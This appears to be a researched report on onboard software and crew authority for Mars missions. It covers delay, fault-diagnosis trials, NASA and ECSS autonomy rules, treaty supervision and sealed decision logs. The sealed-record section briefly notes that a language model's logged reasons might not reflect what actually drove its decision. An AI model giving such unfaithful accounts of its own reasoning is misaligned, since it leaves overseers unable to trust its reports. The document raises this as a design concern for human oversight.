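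Frank and colleagues list both the 105-day Mars-500 study and an earlier NEEMO mission as having 20-minute delays, but neither simulated a system failure. These simulations therefore could not show whether a crew could save its ship without timely help from Earth.

The space station is more realistic but harder to use for experiments. Kintz and Palinkas (2016), in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, warn that researchers have to work around the station's operations and the astronauts' priorities. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, report that when researchers asked astronauts how to cope with delays, the astronauts' suggestions included more crew autonomy and less back-and-forth with the ground.

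Crews can also take over some routine planning. Station astronauts cannot normally rearrange their own schedules, but Marquez (2024) describes a series of HERA missions in which crews did so with different levels of freedom. Scheduling their own work would make Mars crews less dependent on Earth, though it is much easier than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

### What onboard software would do

Software could take over part of mission control's work. If carbon dioxide rose in the cabin, for example, the software would detect the rise, diagnose a failed fan in the air-cleaning system and propose switching to the spare. With permission, it would make the switch and then check that the carbon dioxide was falling.

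NASA has tested each of these steps separately or in combination. The diagnostic software from the 2012 test later ran on the ground, processing live data from the first flight of Orion, NASA's crew capsule. According to ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*, operators could also use it to identify which further failure would be worst. In another demonstration, software started up an equipment rack on the space station without help from ground controllers.

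#### Seven months on the space station

The most useful test of diagnosis took place on the space station. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes how crews took responsibility for a water analyser and a set of laptops for seven months. Specialists on the ground normally plan the analyser's work, check its results and diagnose its faults. During the test, the crew did this with the help of onboard software, while ground controllers made their own assessments for comparison.

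One program compared the analyser's behaviour with past data to find anything unusual. Another used an engineering model to detect and diagnose faults, and a third recommended when to run tests and maintenance.

| Task | Correct results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend activities | 28 of 31 | Two errors involved schedule changes on Earth and one a design flaw |
| Notice unusual behaviour | 52 of 59 | Five false alarms and two missed problems |
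| Detect faults | 59 of 59 | Nothing |
| Diagnose actual faults | 2 of 4 | The model did not include the true causes |

The paper's 96% score for diagnosis includes 55 runs with no fault to diagnose. When there was a fault, the software identified it only half the time. In one case, it attributed a high temperature to the analyser's chiller when a failure elsewhere had heated the cabin. The correct explanation appeared in another part of the same software, but the diagnostic program could not easily obtain the cabin temperature.

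The crew correctly judged whether the analyser was working normally in 14 of 15 cases. The analyser was working normally in 11 of them, so the result is limited evidence that the crew could detect problems. They recognised three of the four problems that occurred.

The analyser stopped during a test because its water bag was underfilled. The software helped the astronaut identify the problem, and the astronaut confirmed it by looking at the bag. When this had happened before, the crew and ground team had needed several exchanges to find the cause, which could have taken hours at Mars.

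The test covered a small part of the station. Its two systems had 277 possible faults, compared with about 13,000 for the whole station, and took the crew no more than 10 minutes a week to manage. The software sometimes ran up to six times slower than in ground tests. That delay was tolerable for a water analyser but might not be during a pressure leak.

### Daphne-AT: better results for students than for crews

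Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant that looks for faults in life-support data, suggests causes and finds the right procedure. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which 12 people with technical backgrounds each tried to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it.

They resolved an average of 4.1 faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it. Their average workload score fell from 66 to 46. Their awareness of the situation also appeared to improve, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

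The advantage did not carry over to a more realistic test. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the assistant made no significant difference to how long eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, took to resolve faults during 45-day stays in HERA. Daniel Selva, who led the research, attributes this partly to the crews' greater training and extra practice with the assistant and the faults.

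The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence of how much Daphne-AT would help astronauts with familiar faults. The system might still help them with unfamiliar faults, or after months without practice. More than 70% of the laboratory participants considered it reliable and trustworthy, but that does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers are now testing assistants based on language models. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) asked seven people in a simulated Mars mission how they felt about using one called Harmony. They did not measure whether its advice was correct.

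A useful test should also compare the assistant with delayed help from Earth. The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) describes an experiment in which the crew worked with no support, with a chatbot, with mission support at a 10-minute delay, or with both. That comparison is closer to a Mars crew's actual choice, since waiting for Earth will still be better for many problems that develop slowly.

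### Who decides when nobody is available

A crew may be unable to make a decision in time because its members are asleep, ill or outside on a spacewalk. If four astronauts took turns watching the ship around the clock, each would have a six-hour shift every day. If two were on the surface and two in orbit, each would need a 12-hour shift, which would leave little time for anything else. The crew would probably have to rely on alarms for at least part of the day.

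An astronaut woken by an alarm might need 5 minutes to reach a display and another 10 to check the readings and choose a response. A fault that becomes critical within those 15 minutes would still need an automatic response. In the earlier coolant leak example, a decision from Earth took 80 minutes at a light time of 20 minutes. The astronaut's judgement would therefore matter most for faults that become critical 15 to 80 minutes after they begin.

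The time a crew needs to check a fault depends on where the astronauts are. If both people on a ship were outside, they might need much longer to return and check it. Letting the crew overrule the software does not help if nobody can do so in time. Designers also have to decide how long the software should wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes.

For some faults, the software could make the ship safe first and let the crew choose the permanent repair. For example, it might close the two valves on either side of a coolant leak and wait for a crew member to wake up and decide whether to open up the cooling system. That would preserve most of the crew's authority, as long as closing the valves did not create a more urgent problem.

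Mission control's role also becomes less clear during a fast emergency, because its advice may arrive after the crew has changed the ship's condition. In interviews by Karasinski and colleagues, HERA participants described ignoring messages that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. Ignoring an outdated message is sensible, but the crew could also dismiss a warning it needs. Each instruction from Earth should therefore state which readings it relies on and when the spacecraft sent them.

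### Over-reliance and loss of skill

An astronaut who is awake may still accept bad advice. Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies, often without checking its answer against other evidence.

The station experiment provides one possible example of over-reliance on software. When the analyser failed during a test that drew water through a hose, the software diagnosed an empty sample bag and advised checking for leaks. The diagnosis had to be wrong because the test did not use a sample bag, yet the crew recommended the same check. The real cause was a faulty container of buffer solution, a possibility the software's designers had not considered. The crew may have reached its answer independently, so this case does not prove over-reliance, but it does show that adding a person does not guarantee that the software's mistakes will be caught.

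Stronger evidence comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied airline pilots in simulated flights where they could miss a problem or follow a false automated cue. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that supported the automated cue when there had been none. An astronaut might therefore sincerely but wrongly report having checked the readings.

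The evidence on loss of skill also comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills remained mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

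Those mental tasks resemble the work a Mars crew would take over from mission control. The results may not transfer exactly, because spacecraft faults develop differently from aircraft faults and a Mars crew would have more time to practise. But the crew could plausibly lose skills too. At the station's rate, an urgent incident would occur about once every seven months, too seldom for a crew to stay skilled through real faults alone.

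Regular simulations could fill that gap. Some should require the crew to diagnose a fault without the assistant, and others should include a wrong recommendation. When there is time, the crew could also record its own diagnosis before looking at the software's, which would make its judgement more independent. DART's collision-avoidance system failed because it relied on the same wrong position as its navigation system, and an astronaut who looks only at the assistant's explanation has a similar weakness.

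## Rules on human authority, and how much to delegate

Astronauts can correct a software mistake only if the ship's designers have given them a way to overrule the software. NASA requires such an override on ships that carry its crews. Different rules cover uncrewed European spacecraft, and a private mission would also need a government's permission under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

### NASA's human-rating requirements

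Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a ship is safe enough to carry people. The main directive, NPR 8705.2C, still appears in NASA's list of directives, although its printed expiry date was 10 July 2025. NASA (2023) moved the directive's technical rules, unchanged, into a separate standard. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out very similar rules for other crewed craft that travel beyond low Earth orbit, which would probably include a Mars habitat.

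Under both documents, astronauts must be able to monitor and operate any system if the mission depends on it or if doing so would prevent a disaster or an abort. They must also be able to override high-level automation, such as a change of mode or an automatic abort, and to steer the ship by hand.

NASA defines manual steering as the crew being able to fly any path the ship is capable of. Choosing among paths offered by the guidance software does not count. The rule covers only steering, but the same reasoning applies to an AI assistant that lets a crew choose only among its recommendations.

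Both requirements have exceptions. The crew need not be able to override the automation if switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Manual steering is not required when the craft cannot be steered, such as when it hangs under a parachute. It is also not required early in a launch from Earth, when the safe path is too narrow for a pilot to improve on. Neither document lists a Mars landing as an exception, so under the current text the crew of a Mars lander would need manual control whenever the craft can be steered during the descent.

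In some situations the rules require automation. During a launch from Earth, the ship must start an abort by itself if it detects that a catastrophic failure is coming. For lunar ascent, Bayt requires the ship to be able to finish the manoeuvre without help from the crew or Earth, because strong forces might prevent the astronauts from entering commands. The crew can still override the ship. The same arrangement would be sensible for leaving Mars.

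NASA calls a ship "autonomous" if it can operate without Earth, whether or not the crew is involved. The ship must be able to perform, without contacting Earth, every function whose loss could kill the crew. An astronaut turning a valve meets this requirement, and so does an AI.

Bayt allows an exception for slow hazards if the crew has another ship to go home in. This exception works well at the Moon, which is a few days from Earth. A crew at Mars might wait months for a chance to leave and then travel for months more, and few hazards would develop that slowly.

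The rules allow for human error by requiring a ship to survive at least one accidental wrong action by a crew member or ground controller, even after another system has failed. Both documents state that it is very difficult to prove complex software free of dangerous behaviour, so they don't assume that testing can make it safe, and they require the ship to have a way to limit the harm.

Extra computers may not provide that protection. Bayt warns that identical copies of a program can all fail at once when they meet the same unexpected condition. The preferred remedy is a different system that can take over. Without one, designers must show that the crew or the ship could restart the software before the fault became critical, or justify accepting the risk. Three copies of one learned model would likewise all make the same mistake.

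These rules don't yet fully cover Mars. Bayt's requirements for abandoning a mission cover the Moon and Earth orbit but not Mars, and NASA postponed changes to match its Moon-to-Mars plans until a later revision.

### The European levels of autonomy

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) brings together ESA, national space agencies and companies to agree on engineering standards. Its standard *Space segment operability* (2025) applies only to uncrewed spacecraft and divides routine operations into four levels. ECSS does not rate individual missions, so the examples in the table are approximate.

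| Level | How the spacecraft operates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers command it in real time, with stored commands only for safety | Impractical at Mars |
| E2 | It follows a timed list of commands | The earlier Mars rovers' daily sequences |
| E3 | It responds to events with procedures that people prepared | OSIRIS-REx choosing whether to back away from Bennu |
| E4 | It makes new plans to reach its goals | The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 |

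A higher level does not always give the software more power to do harm. OSIRIS-REx could commit itself to touching an asteroid, while Perseverance's planner, which is closer to E4, can only reschedule work that people have approved. The levels describe how a spacecraft plans, and designers still have to decide what each plan may include.

ECSS handles the delay mainly by requiring that a spacecraft never depend on a response from the ground in less than a set number of hours. Designers choose that number for each mission and set a separate one for critical phases. In safe mode, a deep-space craft should survive without contact for at least the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days, so if the longest conjunction interrupts contact for 14 days, it should survive for at least 24 days. The spacecraft may enter safe mode by itself, but people control its recovery.

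Controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. During normal operations, a function they switch off stays off until they switch it on again. The spacecraft must report every significant action it takes, and its fault reports must include the time and the readings that revealed the problem.

Some of the rules address failures like those on NEAR and DART. One requires fault limits to have a margin above normal readings, which NEAR's acceleration limit lacked. Another requires fault detection to be independent of normal control. DART's collision avoidance wasn't independent, since it relied on the navigation system's faulty estimate.

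### Does a record count as supervision?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities in space. States are also responsible for their own missions, but the supervision clause would matter most for a private company's ship. The treaty does not define "continuing supervision."

Limits approved beforehand resemble authorisation, but they are probably not enough by themselves because the article also requires supervision. Reviewing records afterwards could provide that supervision, but probably only if officials can act on what they find, by tightening the limits or withdrawing the company's licence.

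The state supervises the company rather than each command its spacecraft carries out. Regulators do not approve every thruster firing by a private satellite in Earth orbit, even though a signal reaches it in a fraction of a second, so a 40-minute delay makes little difference to their supervision. Solar conjunction is a greater problem because, for days or weeks, neither the company nor the state can stop the spacecraft.

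Space lawyers disagree about how much Article VI requires. Laura Montgomery argued in testimony to the US Congress in 2017 that it leaves each country to decide which private activities need supervision. Many others think it requires countries to oversee every private space activity for as long as the activity lasts. In 2013, the UN General Assembly adopted recommendations on national space law, suggesting that states could supervise through inspections or reports, and suspend or revoke a licence if necessary. They support the use of records, but they are not binding and do not settle how much a spacecraft's software may decide between reports.

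### A sealed record of decisions

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 essay in The Space Review about US military satellites, calls for rules on which decisions a satellite may make alone and for hardware that enforces them. The satellite would also keep a record, cryptographically protected from later changes, of every decision it made while human approval was impossible. Commanders would review the record once contact returned. The essay calls this "deferred accountability".

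It does not specify how to seal the record. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Anyone in full control of the computer could recalculate all the codes, so a spacecraft should send its latest code to Earth whenever it has a link.

The seal shows that nobody changed the record after the software wrote it, but not that the readings were correct. Schiaparelli could have kept a sealed record of its mistaken altitude, which was below the ground. If a language model made the decision, the reasons it recorded might not be the ones that led to that decision. The record also has to survive the emergency. NEAR's recorders lost their contents when the battery voltage fell.

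Designers can rely more on later review for actions that people can undo, and should set tighter limits beforehand on those they cannot. If the software wrongly switches off an instrument, people can read the record and switch it back on, but if it vents the reserve oxygen by mistake, they can find out why but cannot recover the oxygen.

### What human primacy can mean

Human primacy is the principle that people set the goals and limits and can overrule the machine. They can apply it by approving each action, by setting limits beforehand, or by reviewing what happened and withdrawing permission. Disputes about autonomy become confused when one side takes human primacy to mean approving each action and the other takes it to mean setting limits beforehand.

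Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, distinguish two common arrangements. A robot with a human "in the loop" needs a command before it acts, while a robot with a human "on the loop" acts by itself as a person watches and can veto the action. During a fast event at Mars, a command or veto from Earth would arrive too late, but people on Earth can still set the limits beforehand and review the results.

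A 40-minute delay rules out approval from Earth only for acts that cannot wait for a reply. A rover can wait a day for permission to drill into a rock. On a crewed ship, an astronaut who is awake and has time to check an act can approve it at any distance from Earth.

### The case for delegating widely

According to The Space Review, the laws of physics make autonomy unavoidable. Some people who build space robots agree, at least for certain missions. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, reports on November 2023 interviews with five professionals from different companies. One described a mission with a communication delay of an hour or more and operations lasting only minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything itself.

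The interviewees gave other reasons for delegating. A spacecraft may be unable to send enough data for people to decide quickly, and a large fleet would need too many controllers. Some trusted the software more than a person under pressure, and one worried about operators "going haywire" and using up all the propellant. Waiting can also reduce a mission's scientific return, as the Apophis simulations showed.

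The Space Review's own example is less convincing. It describes a hypothetical satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, with seconds to avoid an attack, and attributes the lack of human control to a "massive light-time delay". A signal takes only about 0.12 seconds to travel that far. The rest of the delay comes from people analysing the threat and obtaining approval. Better procedures could shorten that process, but they can't shorten the time a signal takes to reach Mars.

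### The case for designing craft that can wait

The opposite approach is to build a spacecraft that seldom needs a quick decision. ECSS's rules on response times and safe mode are a practical way to do this. If the spacecraft can wait, many experts with powerful computers can test a remedy before sending it. Its software can also be simpler, and so easier to test.

Cost can favour limiting autonomy. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues described pressure on very expensive missions to "minimize autonomy to what is strictly necessary", and compared developing it to "spending $100 to save a nickel". Another disagreed, expecting autonomy in satellite-servicing robots to repay its cost over time. A third planned to rely heavily on people for the first mission with a new technology, then use the data to develop more autonomy, much as Perseverance's team introduced its planner in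 stages.

Engineers can sometimes give controllers on Earth more time to respond by adding a larger battery or more reserve coolant, though this adds mass. But a larger battery doesn't let a lander pause halfway down, and a crew needs air and cooling even when the ship is in trouble. For those functions, this approach has to include an automatic response or a person on board.

### The case for keeping authority with the crew

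NASA calls the crew's ability to control the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival". Astronauts can inspect damage and notice things the ship has no sensor for. They also bear the risk, which is a good reason to give them more authority than a distant control room or a program.

Giving people control does not always make a mission safer. One company in the study by Smith and colleagues let people abort its system's operations so that they would trust the system more, even though aborting at the wrong moment could increase the risk. The interviewee who described this expected operators to want the power to take over even when it offered no safety benefit.

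NASA's exception for dangerous overrides is better than an abort button that always works, but something has to determine when an override is dangerous. If the software that controls the ship also decides when to lock the crew out, a fault in it could leave them unable to correct the problem. An independent system should apply the lockout, using simple measured conditions such as altitude or whether an engine is firing.

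Another company gave astronauts work they were not strictly needed for so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Regular work could also help a crew keep the skills it needs to take over.

These interviews illustrate how designers make such choices, but five people are too few to establish how common the choices are. Most of the five were engineers or managers who choose the systems rather than operate them.

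### Deciding function by function

A spacecraft can have different levels of autonomy for different functions. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski describe how to choose these levels. They divide each function into four stages: observing what is happening, working out what it means, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has an eight-level scale, from a person doing the work alone to a computer doing it alone. Designers choose the levels by answering questions about how far people would trust the computer and whether automation would be worth its cost.

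The table shows how the four stages might work for two decisions on an imaginary Mars ship.

| Stage | Isolating a coolant leak | Leaving the surface of Mars early |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Software reads the pressure sensors | Software tracks supplies, and the crew reports its condition |
| Work out what it means | Software calculates when the leak will become critical | Software predicts how long supplies will last |
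| Decide | Software chooses a response within preset limits | The crew decides, with advice from Earth |
| Act | Software closes the valves | The crew starts the ascent, which software can finish |

Software does much of the early work in both cases. It also decides whether to close the valves during a leak, because there may be only minutes to act and people can reopen them later. People decide whether to leave early, because leaving would end part of the mission and supplies usually run down slowly enough for them to discuss it.

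Some of the middle levels give people a limited time to veto an action. Designers of a Mars ship would have to specify who holds that veto, because they could appear to give Earth a veto that the signal delay makes unusable. Suppose the software announces that it will act in 30 minutes unless someone objects. If signals take 20 minutes to travel each way, the crew could object in time but Earth could not, because the announcement and the reply would together take 40 minutes.

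Proud and colleagues' method sets the levels of autonomy during design. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998), Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues argue that people should also be able to change them during the mission. For example, an astronaut repairing a fan could take control of it while the software kept running the rest of the air system. The crew could step in at as much detail as they wanted but would seldom have to. Latency-adjusted autonomy is a version of this idea in which the communication delay determines when the levels change.

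Changing the levels during a flight can make it unclear who is in charge. After a shift change, one astronaut might assume the software is controlling a pump that a colleague has taken over. ECSS's rule that a disabled function stays off prevents the software from taking back control, but a function could also stay off because somebody forgot to turn it back on. A crewed ship could show who controls each function and remind the crew when a takeover has lasted longer than planned.

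Designers also have to check how the functions interact. Software that turns the spacecraft to charge its batteries could interfere with software that points the antenna at Earth. ECSS requires spacecraft to avoid or recover from conflicts between automatic actions, and between those actions and commands scheduled by controllers. This checking makes the function-by-function approach more work than a single rule, but it is the only one of the four approaches that lets less urgent decisions wait without delaying urgent ones.

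### Does the delay make AI necessary?

If a fault becomes critical before an answer can arrive from Earth, the spacecraft or its crew has to respond. The response could come from an astronaut, a fixed rule, a planning program or a learned model. It might not need a computer, since a spring-loaded relief valve can release excess pressure by itself. The delay alone is no reason to prefer AI to the other options.

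The delay also does not determine how much freedom the onboard system needs. At the end of its descent, OSIRIS-REx could only continue or back away, although its delay was more than three times as long as that of Deep Space 1, whose Remote Agent could write whole plans. OSIRIS-APEX's planners want more autonomy at Apophis despite a shorter delay. On these missions, the system's freedom depended more on the mission's purpose, work and budget than on the delay.

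The best argument against fixed logic is that it can fail when a fault occurs that nobody foresaw. Schiaparelli, for example, had no procedure for landing with a wrong tilt estimate, and a more flexible system might have landed safely. Engineers cannot write a separate response to every combination of faults, and on a long voyage the crew may encounter some that the engineers missed.

The professionals Smith and colleagues interviewed generally expected people to take over after an unforeseen failure. At Mars, controllers on Earth may be unable to take over in time, and the crew may be asleep or incapacitated. The argument for a more flexible onboard system is strongest then, particularly if the ship has no safe state in which to wait. It is much weaker for an uncrewed orbiter, because safe mode can often protect a spacecraft without identifying the fault.

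A flexible system would also have to choose its actions well. In the underwater-vehicle tests, GPT-5.5 usually included the true cause among its top three explanations, but it failed to abort in two-thirds of the trials in which the weight shifted a long way during a descent. An AI could also endanger a healthy ship by acting on a fault that did not exist.

An invented example shows why both kinds of error matter. Suppose a ship will have one unforeseen emergency on its voyage. A fixed fallback would save it 60% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, so the AI appears to reduce the risk of losing the ship by 20 percentage points. But suppose the AI also checks healthy equipment 1,000 times and wrongly intervenes 0.1% of the time, or once on average. If one in five such interventions destroys the ship, nearly all the benefit disappears.

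Designers could avoid many of those wrong interventions by letting the AI act only after the fixed response had failed. This would work when a battery is draining slowly enough to leave an hour to try both. During a landing there may be time for only one, so people would have to decide before the descent which to trust.
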